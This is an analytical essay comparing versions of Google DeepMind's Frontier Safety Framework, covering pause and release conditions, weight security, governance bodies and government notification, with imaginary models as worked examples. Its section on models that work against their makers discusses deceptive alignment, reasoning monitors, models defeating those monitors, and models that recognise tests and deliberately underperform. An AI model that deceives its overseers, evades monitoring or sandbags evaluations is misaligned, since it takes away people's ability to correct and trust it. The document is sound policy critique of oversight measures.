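Google said these steps were meant "to ensure models will not reach CCLs [Critical Capability Levels] without appropriate security mitigations", and to keep models at a CCL from going into use without appropriate deployment mitigations. That purpose most naturally applies to the additional protocols as well as to the pause. Taken alone, the last "or" seems to let Google respond to a warning just by developing a better warning system.

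Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, triggers the cyber alert while Google still needs two months to finish securing the model's weights. Google could stop training, or it could continue and run finer tests every week. Continuing would be reasonable because Google designed the alert to come early. But if the weekly tests then showed Heron about to reach the CCL with the security work unfinished, Google would have to stop, because more testing would not keep Heron below that level. The "or" therefore let Google delay a pause, but not train Heron past the CCL without that protection.

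The choice between holding "deployment or development" similarly depends on what the hold is meant to achieve. Delaying Heron's release would not keep it below the CCL, because models gain their abilities in training. Google would have to pause development if the missing safeguard was security, but delaying the release would be enough if it was protection against misuse by customers.

The word "appropriate" gave Google more leeway than "or" did. Google had not yet matched its security levels to the CCLs, so it could have called its existing security appropriate for Heron, and a critic could not have used the text to prove otherwise.

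### From "would" to "may" to nothing

In version 2.0, Google wrote that "the response plan may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". This wording replaced one of the firmer verbs on the scale in the first section with "may", so nothing Google did could breach it.

Google also cut the stated purpose of its response, which was probably the greater loss. Under version 1.0, Google could choose how to respond to an alert, but the response had to achieve a stated outcome. Version 2.0 contains no such outcome for development, so Google could keep training Heron towards the CCL without adequate security and still be following a plan that "may involve" a pause. Version 2.0 does keep the outcome for deployment, in a new condition on public releases.

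The new wording improved two details, but neither is worth much because the response itself is optional. Google said a hold would last "until adequate mitigations can be applied", whereas before it had not said how long. It also lowered the trigger slightly, since available safeguards only had to look as if they "may not be sufficient".

In version 2.0, Google said it might pause work on a model too dangerous for its safeguards, and might "conversely" just add more tests for a model still far from a CCL. In version 3.0, it deleted the sentence about pausing but kept the one about adding tests, which became the option to move the alert threshold in version 3.1. Google still says that most response plans will centre on mitigations, but the only special case it describes is one where the model raises little concern.

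Making the pause optional was a bigger change than later deleting it, because Google can stop a project whenever it likes, and a policy doesn't have to list everything a company is free to do. Still, readers of version 2.0 at least learned that Google had considered stopping, and under what circumstances.

The closest replacement is a list of conditions, added in version 3.0, under which a model at a CCL poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". This implies that Google would stop developing a model that failed them, which may be why METR's comparison covering version 3.0 still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The implication is fair but weak for development. Google applies the condition about deployment mitigations only to deployment, so poor security is the only listed problem that could hold up training,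 and Google can meet the security condition by judging its existing protection adequate.

An alert also affects release less than it used to. Under version 3.0, a model that has not reached a CCL "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of severe risk", even if it has crossed an alert threshold, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Google still says it will examine such a model and write a response plan, and it notes in a footnote that it applies ordinary safeguards to all its models. Under version 1.0, the same alert would also have raised the question of whether the safeguards for the next level were ready.

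### Release "only after" approval

The release condition began in version 1.0 as part of "Deployment Level 2", one of several sets of safeguards that Google called illustrative. At this level, Google would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and release the model "only after the robustness of safeguards has been demonstrated to meet the target". Google did not say which CCLs, if any, would require this level.

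In version 2.0, Google turned the entry into a process for every misuse CCL, and in later versions it widened the process further.

| Version | Which deployments must wait | What they wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Those under Deployment Level 2, which Google had not tied to any CCL | Proof that the safeguards meet a target |
| 2.0 | General public releases of a model at a misuse CCL | A governance body finds the safety case adequate |
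| 3.0 | All external deployments of a model at a misuse or AI-research CCL; for AI-research CCLs, also large-scale internal ones | The governance function finds the safety case adequate |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0, but also at a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), and with "high-risk" internal deployments in place of large-scale ones | The governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL |

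"Take place only after" is among the firmest phrases in any version because it makes release depend on a favourable decision. If the review goes badly, Google cannot release the model. A promise to "review the safety case before deployment" would have been weaker, because Google could keep it by holding a review, disliking what it found and releasing the model anyway. The actual wording also requires approval to come before release, and a model at two CCLs needs a favourable finding on both. Google added no qualifier such as "where appropriate", so a single release without approval would break the commitment.

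Google's announcement of version 3.0 is looser here than the PDF. Flynn and colleagues wrote that "we conduct safety case reviews prior to external launches", but did not say that Google has to be satisfied by the review. They also described risks reduced to "manageable levels", but the word "manageable" does not appear in any of the PDFs' standards.

The condition applies only if Google itself finds that a model has reached a capability level, and Google's governance function then decides whether the safety case or the remaining risk is good enough. The rule covers every CCL, but Google gave up the version 1.0 language under which Deployment Level 2 involved safeguards "aimed at keeping numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount". Google never published such a target, but a target fixed in advance is harder to relax when a launch date is close than a judgment of adequacy made at the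 time.

### What counts as a release?

Version 2.0 had a large gap because Google defined general availability as public deployment for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". This excluded trials for selected customers, and it might also have excluded a public release that Google described as experimental, however many people used it. Such labels became important in the later dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.0 closed the gap by using the phrase "external deployments" instead.

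Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google gave the model first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, without guardrails. Under version 2.0, a release with access this restricted would not have needed approval, even at the cyber CCL. Under version 3.1, it is an external deployment, so if Argon had reached the CCL, the governance function would have had to accept the remaining risk before the release.

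It might also fall under the exemption from full assessment for "low-risk external deployments", which Google's glossary defines as small, private releases "restricted to particular external groups or organizations". The definition depends on who receives the model and does not mention whether its safeguards are switched on. That may be fine for vetted defenders, but a small release without safeguards could do more damage than a larger one with them if someone malicious gained access to a single recipient's account.

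Google seems to have assessed Argon thoroughly. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a CCL assessment for cyber attacks and a section on the programme for defenders. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, twelve days after Kovacs's article. But we can't tell from those dates whether Google kept to the release condition, because the condition concerns when Google made an internal decision. Google could have approved the release on time and published its reasons later.

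### Use inside Google

A model that can speed up AI research could cause serious harm without being released, for example by building flaws into its successors. In version 3.0, Google therefore extended the release condition for AI-research CCLs to "large scale internal deployments", but didn't say what counted as large scale. In version 3.1, it replaced the phrase with "high-risk internal deployments", defined as uses, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems, "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios".

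The two phrases cover different uses of a model. Suppose 50,000 Google employees use a model to summarise meetings, while ten engineers use it to rewrite the software that guards the company's servers. Version 3.0 covers the summaries but probably not the engineers' work. Version 3.1 covers the engineers' work, which is the more dangerous use, but probably not the summaries. The newer wording also depends more on Google's judgment. An auditor could check the number of users, but somebody at Google has to imagine how things might go wrong to apply the phrase "potential to enable".

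Neither version requires approval for internal use of a model that has reached only a misuse CCL, so Google could use Heron internally without a safety case even if it had reached the cyber CCL. In version 3.1, Google said this was because background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already dealt with the risk of misuse by its own staff. That reason doesn't cover a model that causes harm while a well-meaning employee is using it, which Google addresses under misalignment.

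Google ended its account of the process in version 3.0 by saying "we believe that we are able to" make informed decisions about risk and "reliably prevent" unacceptably dangerous models from going into use. In version 3.1 it removed "reliably", which made the claim a little more modest. Both versions state what Google believes it can do, without promising success.

### "If, for example"

The governance function needs some standard for approval. In version 3.0, Google wrote that a model at a misuse CCL poses an acceptable risk "if, for example", its deployment mitigations have reduced the risk enough and its weights are secure enough. "For example" meant that Google could also accept the risk on grounds it had not listed. Google removed the phrase in version 3.1.

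The deletion is an improvement because most readers would take a list introduced by "if" in a policy as complete, even though "if" does not strictly mean "only if". It also makes it clearer that a model has to meet both conditions. Google put no "and" between them, so in version 3.0 they could be read as two alternative examples.

The open-ended wording is now in the conditions. Google judges the deployment mitigations "based on considerations such as" their effectiveness, the scale of the release and past incidents, so it can also consider anything else it thinks relevant. It has also loosened the wording about what its assessment of the safeguards covers. In version 2.0, the safety case for misuse was to be written "taking into account" factors such as the likelihood of misuse. In version 3.0, it "could take into account" a longer list. The list for AI research kept the firmer wording until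 version 3.1, when Google changed that to "could" as well.

The remaining language relies mostly on adjectives. In version 3.0, a model's risk was acceptable if mitigations had brought it to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", which Google would judge partly by "whether the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level". That definition is circular. Version 3.1 is more directly circular, since it says the remaining risk is acceptable if Google assesses that mitigations have brought it to an acceptable level.

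The three words differ in meaning. "Appropriate" means that something fits the situation, without specifying what the situation requires. "Acceptable" suggests a limit that somebody is willing to live with, which at least raises the question of who accepts the risk, and on whose behalf. "Proportionate" describes how one quantity relates to another. The word makes sense when Google says that stronger safeguards should go with greater dangers, but a level of risk "proportionate to the risk" compares risk with itself. Presumably Google meant that the effort should be proportionate.

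In a note to the criteria, Google adds that proportionality means "balancing safety with innovation", so a model's benefits can affect how much risk Google will accept. A company that accepted no risk could release nothing, but the people who would suffer from a severe attack may not be the people who gain from the release. Google names no level of risk that it would reject regardless of the benefits. It also admits in the note that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

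### Heron and a rival with weaker safeguards

From version 3.0 onwards, Google may count the weakness of other companies' safeguards in favour of releasing its own model. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

Suppose Heron has reached the cyber CCL, and a rival model at the same level, Kestrel, is already public. A hundred would-be attackers are looking for help. Kestrel's safeguards stop 60 of them, so 40 get help. Heron's safeguards would stop 90.

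With no rival on the market, releasing Heron would help ten attackers. With Kestrel already out, only the 60 attackers Kestrel stopped still need Heron. If Heron stops nine in ten of those too, its release helps six more attackers rather than ten, so Google's reasoning is right about the direction of the effect. The size of the reduction depends on which attackers can beat Heron. If only the most skilled can, and all of them have already beaten Kestrel, Heron adds nothing. It could add as many as ten if the two models have different weaknesses.

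There is a good argument for counting this. If Google held Heron back, the 40 successful attackers would still have Kestrel, and honest customers who might have switched to a safer product would stay with it. A rule that didn't account for rivals could make a careful company wait while its less cautious rivals supplied the whole market.

The risk adds up when every company reasons this way. Suppose five companies release equally good models one after another, and each model stops nine in ten of the attackers who try it but has different weaknesses from the others. Out of 100 attackers, the first release helps ten, the second helps nine more, the third about eight, the fourth about seven, and the fifth between six and seven. Each company after the first can truthfully say that it added less risk than the one before, yet by the end about 41 attackers have succeeded.

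The comparison can also go out of date. If Kestrel's maker withdraws it after a month, new attackers will depend on Heron, and the added risk from keeping Heron public returns to ten in every hundred. Under version 3.1, Google "may" update its risk assessment, but it doesn't commit to doing so when a rival model improves or is withdrawn.

Under version 1.0, Google would have needed appropriate deployment mitigations to release Heron, and Kestrel would not have affected the decision. Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to find Heron's safety case adequate before a general release. Google did not list rivals as a factor in that safety case, though its list was open-ended. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Kestrel counts in favour of any external release of Heron, as one consideration among several. It shouldn't be enough alone, because Google has to find that Heron's own mitigations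 brought the risk to an acceptable level.

Google had already mentioned rivals in version 2.0, in much broader terms. It wrote in the introduction that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made every undertaking in the document conditional on what competitors did. Google removed this condition in version 3.0, where it also made rivals a consideration in the release decision. The change helps anyone trying to hold Google to the text, because a consideration that Google weighs for one model is easier to examine than a reservation about the entire policy.

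The rival factor applies only to misuse. Google left it off the list for AI-research CCLs, which makes sense because if a model might undermine the people supervising it at Google, a similar problem at another company doesn't reduce that risk.

### Models that work against their makers

In version 1.0, Google made almost no commitments about misaligned models. It mentioned misaligned AI only under "Future work", as a possible addition that "may require additional Framework components".

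Version 2.0 had a section on deceptive alignment, Google's term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The first danger level covered models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control". For such models, Google wrote, "we believe applying an automated monitor" to the model's written-out reasoning "is an effective mitigation". Google did not firmly commit to using this safeguard, saying elsewhere that monitoring "may be applied". It also said that AI developers "should" write safety cases for deceptive alignment and test their monitors against models trying to evade them.

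In version 3.0, monitoring became "one possible mitigation". Google called the misalignment section "illustrative only", attached no acceptance criteria to it and dropped the advice about safety cases and tests. Two months later, its report on Gemini 3 Pro accordingly listed misalignment as "an exploratory area".

Google also moved part of the problem into the section on AI research, where safety cases now had to address misalignment as well as misuse, and where the release condition applied in full. Flynn and colleagues presented this as an expansion to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. It was an expansion for models good enough to transform AI research, but Google said less than before about models that were merely stealthy.

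Version 3.1 uses firmer wording for a model that reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Google "will carry out" periodic assessments, and if they show that internal use is too risky without extra safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, "these will be applied". Over three versions, Google went from saying it believed in monitoring, to saying it might do it, to saying it will do it if its own assessment calls for it.

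When Google made its verbs firmer, it also gave the danger level a lower label. The new TCL has almost the same definition as the first danger level from version 2.0, including the wording about being unable to rule out the loss of human control. Google used to treat that level as a CCL and now treats it as a TCL, so a model that reaches it doesn't need a safety case. Google didn't explain why it no longer classes significantly undermining human control as severe. The analyst's note *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

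A model at the TCL can also pass if Google finds either that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities that would be required" to cause significant harm. The second option is reasonable in principle, because a model that could deceive its makers may have no tendency to do so. But such a model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. Google is aware of this problem, and its report on Argon has a section on whether the model knew it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed, though that section is part of the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

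Version 3.1 also drops the second danger level from versions 2.0 and 3.0, which described a model so stealthy that monitoring its output could no longer rule out a loss of control. Dropping the level removed no protection, because Google had no safeguard for it and said only that it was researching one. The levels above the TCL now measure how well a model can do AI research, not how well it can hide its reasoning. A model could learn to defeat its monitors long before it could replace a team of researchers, and version 3.1 would still place it only at the TCL.

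## Did Google promise a level of security for model weights, or recommend one?

Google recommended, rather than promised, a level of security for model weights. Since version 2.0 of the Framework, Google has named a security level for each Critical Capability Level (CCL) for misuse and AI research, always using the verb "recommend". It made firmer statements about security in versions 1.0 and 3.1, but those statements did not specify a level.

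### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a model's weights to another computer can remove the safeguards Google trained into the model. The thief also avoids Google's monitoring and account checks, because those run on Google's own servers. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 post that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". Google also can't recall a stolen copy the way it can withdraw a model that it released too early.

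Google measures protection against theft on a five-level scale from a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the kind of attacker a company could probably keep out. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary lists 38 distinct methods of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

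| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Nearest level in version 1.0 | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None given | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None given | Misuse CCLs (raised to "2+" in version 3.1) |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 1 and 2 | Models that accelerate AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 2 and 3 | Models that automate AI research |
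| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 4 | Nowhere |

The highest security level is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

Google uses RAND's goals but not its "benchmarks", the concrete measures that the report suggests for each level. Google has reason to leave them out, since Nevo and colleagues warn that they are not a complete standard. But without them, an auditor has no checklist for judging whether security is "generally aligned with" Level 2, as Google recommends.

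### From "may be applied" to "we recommend"

In version 1.0, Google listed five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, that "may be applied" to model weights. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. At Level 4, even Google's staff would generally have no access to the weights. Google promised to match these levels to the CCLs later. In the meantime, as Stein-Perlman complained in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, nothing connected the mitigations to test results or other triggers. Google came closest to promising a level of security when it said it aimed to keep models below the CCLs until they had "appropriate" security, which could have meant any of the five levels.

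Google first matched security levels to capability levels in version 2.0, but as a recommendation. It described the security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and it included itself in that field.

The recommended levels also look low compared with version 1.0. Google had put its old Level 1, the first step above ordinary practice, at roughly RAND Level 3, but it now recommended RAND Level 2 for weapons and cyber attacks. In his review of version 2.0, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Level 2 should be the minimum for any model worth deploying, and that a model at any CCL needed at least Level 3.

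This was not a straightforward cut, because Google had never assigned a level to any CCL. The comparison is also approximate, since version 1.0 cites RAND's interim report from 2023. But Google seems to have intended stronger security for at least some models. In version 1.0, the safeguards under "Deployment Level 2" included "Security Level 2", which Google roughly equated with RAND Level 3 to 4. When Google turned Deployment Level 2 into its process for every misuse CCL, it left out that security level. Since version 3.0, "security level 2" has meant RAND's Level 2, so the term now describes a weaker standard.

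Google explained its choices in version 2.0. For weapons, it argued that the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyber attacks, it expected defences to improve as models did, which made the harm from a theft harder to estimate. In both cyber entries, it also considered that strong security could hinder innovation.

The cyber argument is reasonable, though it relies on defenders keeping up. The weapons argument has a gap, because someone other than the thief could use a stolen model. A skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, so that anyone with suitable computers could run the model. Google wrote that a leak "could be highly damaging".

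### Is security worth less if rivals don't bother?

Google begins its case for recommending security to everyone by claiming that AI safety is "a global public good". People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. In its February 2025 post, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are much less valuable if others don't take them.

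Suppose four companies, including Google, have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If Google spent heavily on security and cut its own chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 1 − (0.98 × 0.8³), or about 50%. If all four did the same, it would fall to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

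Google's spending therefore removes about nine percentage points of risk, but it would remove 18 if Google had the only such model. The rivals' weak security halves the benefit to society, while Google still pays the whole cost. Strong security can also slow the researchers who work with the weights, so a careful company might lose its lead to a rival that takes less care.

The benefit could be even smaller if thieves always attack the least protected company, because improving Google's security may achieve almost nothing while an easier target remains. Likewise, if another company has published the weights of an equally capable model, guarding Google's weights does little to prevent misuse.

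But models are rarely equally capable. When a company builds the first model that greatly accelerates AI research, a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Google could well be that company, and it recommends its highest security levels for models of this kind. It also has a selfish reason to protect its weights, because a competitor could use them. The argument shows that security is worth less when a company acts alone, but it doesn't support Google's stronger claim, in every version since 2.0, that its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

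### A condition on the whole Framework

This argument is also the basis for the condition in version 2.0 that Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend" on what other companies did. Google argued that "certain mitigations" lose much of their value unless others adopt them, but it applied the condition more broadly, to "the protocols described in this Framework".

Those protocols include testing, which shows Google what its own models can do whether or not other companies test theirs. Reporting a dangerous model to a government is just as useful when other companies don't report theirs. Safeguards against misuse are less valuable when rivals lack them, but they keep some of their value. Google also applied the argument to models that deceive their makers, reasoning that every dangerous system needs safeguards. That is true, but a rival's failure to monitor its models is no reason for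 Google to stop monitoring its own.

More generously, Google may have meant "the protocols" to cover only the mitigations it had just mentioned. The sentence allows this reading, though two sentences earlier Google had used "the protocols" for its whole approach. The table of CCLs in version 2.0 is more precise, because Google added that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole" only for Level 4, the most expensive level it recommends. A condition limited to Level 4 would have fitted the argument much better.

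Google could have written a more useful condition even for Level 4. If it had said "we will move to Level 4 once these three companies do", each of the others would have had a reason to move, because its own spending would have helped get Google to move too. The actual wording, "may depend", allowed Google to stay where it was even if every rival adopted the protocols. Google also didn't say which companies counted or how similar their protocols had to be. By METR's count, eleven of twelve published policies cover the security of weights, but nobody could tell from version 2.0 whether that was enough to meet Google's condition.

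Regulation is another way to address a collective-action problem. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and found that a successful system needs four things: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Google's recommendation offers a version of the requirements, but the other three need somebody with authority over the whole industry.

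### Does a conditional policy fulfil a commitment?

Tyler Johnston, who had just published a report card on the companies' safety policies, made the sharpest objection to the condition in a comment on Mowshowitz's review. Mowshowitz himself praised Google for saying that everyone needed to take these precautions.

Google released version 2.0 of the framework days before the deadline for the commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. Johnston asked whether anything in those commitments let a company abandon its promises if others did worse. If not, he doubted that a policy with such a disclaimer could fulfil them. He did not object to a company describing non-binding plans, as long as it labelled them as non-binding.

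The wording of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mostly supports him. Companies "will" adhere to the commitments, and they are to find extra mitigations as needed "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Neither passage makes an exception for a company whose rivals are careless. The companies also agreed to take account of emerging best practice, which could justify adjusting a security measure in light of what others do but could hardly justify dropping a whole set of protocols.

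A conditional promise can still be a real commitment, so Johnston's objection goes too far if it means otherwise. "I'll pay half if you pay half" is a commitment because both people can tell when the money is due. Google's sentence fails as a commitment because "may" leaves the condition undefined. Still, publishing a framework had some value as a step towards meeting the commitments, and there is no sign that Google ever used the condition to skip anything.

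In version 3.0, Google deleted the condition, which had been the broadest escape clause in the Framework. Flynn and colleagues didn't mention the deletion in their announcement, and version 3.0 has no list of changes.

### "Or we otherwise assess"

Google continued to take its rivals' security into account after the deletion. In version 3.0, it made security one of the grounds on which it can accept the risk of developing or deploying a model at a CCL. This gave the recommended levels a role in a decision for the first time. But a model can pass either if its security reaches the recommended level or if, in Google's words, "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate".

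Google's main example of adequate security is protection that matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google doesn't specify whether this means the best-protected of those models, a typical one or the worst-protected. It also doesn't exclude its own models, although it specifies a "non-Google" model in the passage on safeguards against misuse. On a literal reading, matching one badly protected model would be enough. Google probably had a fairer comparison in mind but didn't state it in the text.

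Google also changed its reasons for lowering a recommended level. In version 2.0, it might do so if a model was no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the similar models only had to have "weaker security applied", whether or not they had caused harm. Weaker security on similar models reduces the benefit of protecting Google's, but it doesn't show whether a thief could do harm with the capability.

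In both versions, Google could also lower the security level if it judged that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks. This exception is sensible, because guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless. But Google alone makes that judgment, and publishing weights is as hard to reverse as a theft.

### Level 2+ and "state-of-the-art" security

Google raised its recommendation for misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1. This level is RAND's Level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures "may include" background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. Google also widened the goal beyond preventing theft to include preventing unauthorised changes to the weights, which matters because an attacker could make a model more dangerous without stealing it.

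These are roughly the attackers that RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop, so Google has moved some way towards what Mowshowitz wanted. Google still treats Level 3 as higher, with further measures to prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the change especially valuable now that AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

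Google hardly changed its reasons, though. It still says that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be as capable as RAND's third class of attackers, which includes criminal syndicates, but that was an argument for staying at Level 2. Google now worries more about such attackers, but it doesn't explain why it changed its mind or why it stopped short of Level 3.

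Google's firmest statement on security in version 3.1 is "we implement state-of-the-art security mitigations". Google describes its own actions in the present tense and doesn't mention rivals. But "state-of-the-art" could mean the best protection anyone knows how to build, or the best that companies currently use. Google refers to its Secure AI Framework, a general approach to protecting AI systems, which includes "strong security foundations" and "automated defenses". An auditor couldn't determine from either phrase which attackers Google could keep out.

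Google kept the alternative test in version 3.1 and added that it may judge security adequate "based on mitigations already in place". For a model that reaches only a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), Google recommends no security level, so its judgment is the only test.

Google wrote in version 3.1 that it may wait and choose specific mitigations "when a T/CCL is reached" (a TCL or a CCL). Waiting can help with safeguards such as filters, which Google can adjust quickly. It is riskier for security, because the necessary protection "will take time" to build, as Google DeepMind said in 2025.

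### A model that speeds up AI research

Suppose Google built a model called Osprey that could design and run AI experiments, and AI progress doubled in speed over the year its researchers used it. Google recommends RAND Level 3 security for such a model, but suppose it kept Osprey's weights at Level 2 and continued training it. No real model seems to have sped up AI progress this much. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

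| Version | Security that the text calls for | Has Google broken its word? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Appropriate" security before the model reaches the CCL | Arguably |
| 2.0 | Level 3, as a recommendation to the field | No |
| 3.0 | Level 3, or security that Google judges adequate, as examples of what is acceptable | Not clearly, even without such a judgment |
| 3.1 | Level 3, or security that Google judges adequate | Yes, if Google never made that judgment |

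A critic's best argument about the level itself comes from Version 1.0, where Google warned that mismanaging such a model could help malicious actors build advanced AI of their own. Google also said it would apply appropriate mitigations to models that reached the warning threshold. RAND's Level 2 is below the first step that Google then listed above "Status quo", so to justify Level 2, Google would have to argue that more or less ordinary security was appropriate for a model with that risk. That would be hard to defend, but the text doesn't rule it out.

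If Google stayed at Level 2 under version 2.0, it would fall below the minimum it recommends, but it wouldn't be breaking a promise. If rivals also stayed at Level 2, Google could cite the sentence saying that its adoption might depend on theirs.

To rely on the alternative test in Version 3.0, Google would have to judge Level 2 adequate for Osprey, although it says in the same document that such a model calls for "substantially strengthened security". Google could argue that Level 2 is adequate because it also expects research to speed up through whole systems of models and tools, which makes the weights alone less valuable. If Google made no such judgment, it could still say that the two routes were only examples.

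Google removed that last defence in version 3.1 by deleting "for example". If it kept training Osprey without reaching Level 3 or judging Level 2 adequate, it would break its own rule, at least on the ordinary reading of "if". An auditor with access to Google's records could check whether Google had made that judgment, but outsiders couldn't. This illustrates the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

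When Osprey reaches the CCL also depends on the version. In version 1.0, the CCL covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, and in version 2.0, one that "can or has been used" to do so. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" to do so and has sped up progress as a result. Under version 2.0, Google's recommendation of Level 3 could apply as soon as tests showed that Osprey could significantly accelerate research. Under version 3.1, it applies only after AI progress has sped up, and a thief could have taken the weights months earlier. Google could still strengthen its security when Osprey crosses an alert threshold, but it doesn't promise to reach Level 3 by then.

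## What did Google say about oversight, telling governments and revising the text?

Google named the bodies that oversee the Framework only in version 2.0. Later versions give the overseers more to decide without identifying them. Google's aim of warning governments about a dangerous model has hardly changed since version 2.0, and it has so many conditions that it may rarely apply. Google first made a vague promise to revise the text, then specified a yearly update, and later a yearly review.

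### From three councils to a "function"

Google did not name an overseer in version 1.0. It said it would write a response plan when a model triggered an alert, but did not say who would approve it.

In version 2.0, Google wrote that response plans "will be reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies". It gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Because these councils were only examples, Google could have used a different body. It was more specific in the next sentence, where it wrote that the AGI Safety Council "will periodically review the implementation of the Framework".

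Google removed all three names in version 3.0 and did not restore them in version 3.1.

| Version | Overseer | What the overseer approves or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None named | Nothing specified |
| 2.0 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils as examples | Response plans; safety cases before general release; how Google implements the Framework |
| 3.0 | "The appropriate governance function"; "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Safety cases before release, and material updates to them; a yearly assessment of the Framework |
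| 3.1 | The same two phrases | As in 3.0, plus the remaining risk of models at a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) and exemptions for low-risk releases |

The overseers gained several tasks, but the framework stopped requiring them to approve response plans. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks without reaching the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to approve Google's response. Version 3.0, which applied when the model came out, still required Google to write a plan but did not require anyone in particular to approve it. The model did not need a safety case either, so the governance function did not have to be involved in its release.

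The change of name matters because a council has members and meetings. A journalist can ask whether it met before a launch, and a former member can say that the council was never shown the model. If Google disbands the council, the Framework becomes visibly out of date. A "function" is a job that somebody does. It could belong to a committee, a single executive or the team that wants to launch the product, and Google can reassign it without revising the Framework.

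Suppose an employee reveals that Google released Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, over the AGI Safety Council's objections. Under version 2.0, Google could reply that another body had approved the safety case, so naming suitable bodies gave less protection than it seemed to. But people could then ask which body, and why Google had bypassed a council it had listed as suitable. Under version 3.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether the council's objections should have counted, because they don't know whether the council is the governance function, advises it or still exists.

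According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, and some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Outsiders also cannot tell from version 3.1 whether any of these people carry out or advise the governance function. If they do, the move would put some of the people involved in judging Google's models in a different part of the company without any change to the Framework's text.

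Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, in which Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, and procedures for escalating problems, but doesn't say who runs them or who makes the final decision. Readers therefore can't tell from the Framework alone whether the responsibilities are clearly defined. Rijo counted this section among the editorial changes, which seems right.

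Google may have dropped the names because companies often rename and merge committees, and it didn't want to reissue the Framework each time. But the words "such as" had already dealt with most of that problem. Google could also name the approving body in its report on each model, without changing the Framework, which would tell outsiders more than a list of possible councils did.

Staff can also provide oversight, since they may be the first to notice a skipped step. Anthropic publishes a separate policy on reporting noncompliance with its framework and protecting those who report it from retaliation. Google offers nothing comparable in any version of the Framework. The "escalation procedures" in version 3.1 might include a route for such complaints, but Google doesn't describe the procedures.

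### When would Google tell a government?

In version 1.0, Google was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies". It replaced this in version 2.0 with an aim to share information with governments, which it has kept with small changes. Under version 3.1, all of the following must hold before the aim applies:

1. The model has reached a CCL. An alert or a TCL is not enough.
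2. The resulting risk is "unmitigated".
3. The risk is also "material".
4. The risk is to "overall public safety", which probably excludes harm to a single company or a small group of customers.
5. Google itself has assessed that the first four conditions hold.
6. There is an appropriate authority to tell, and telling it "will facilitate safety of frontier AI".

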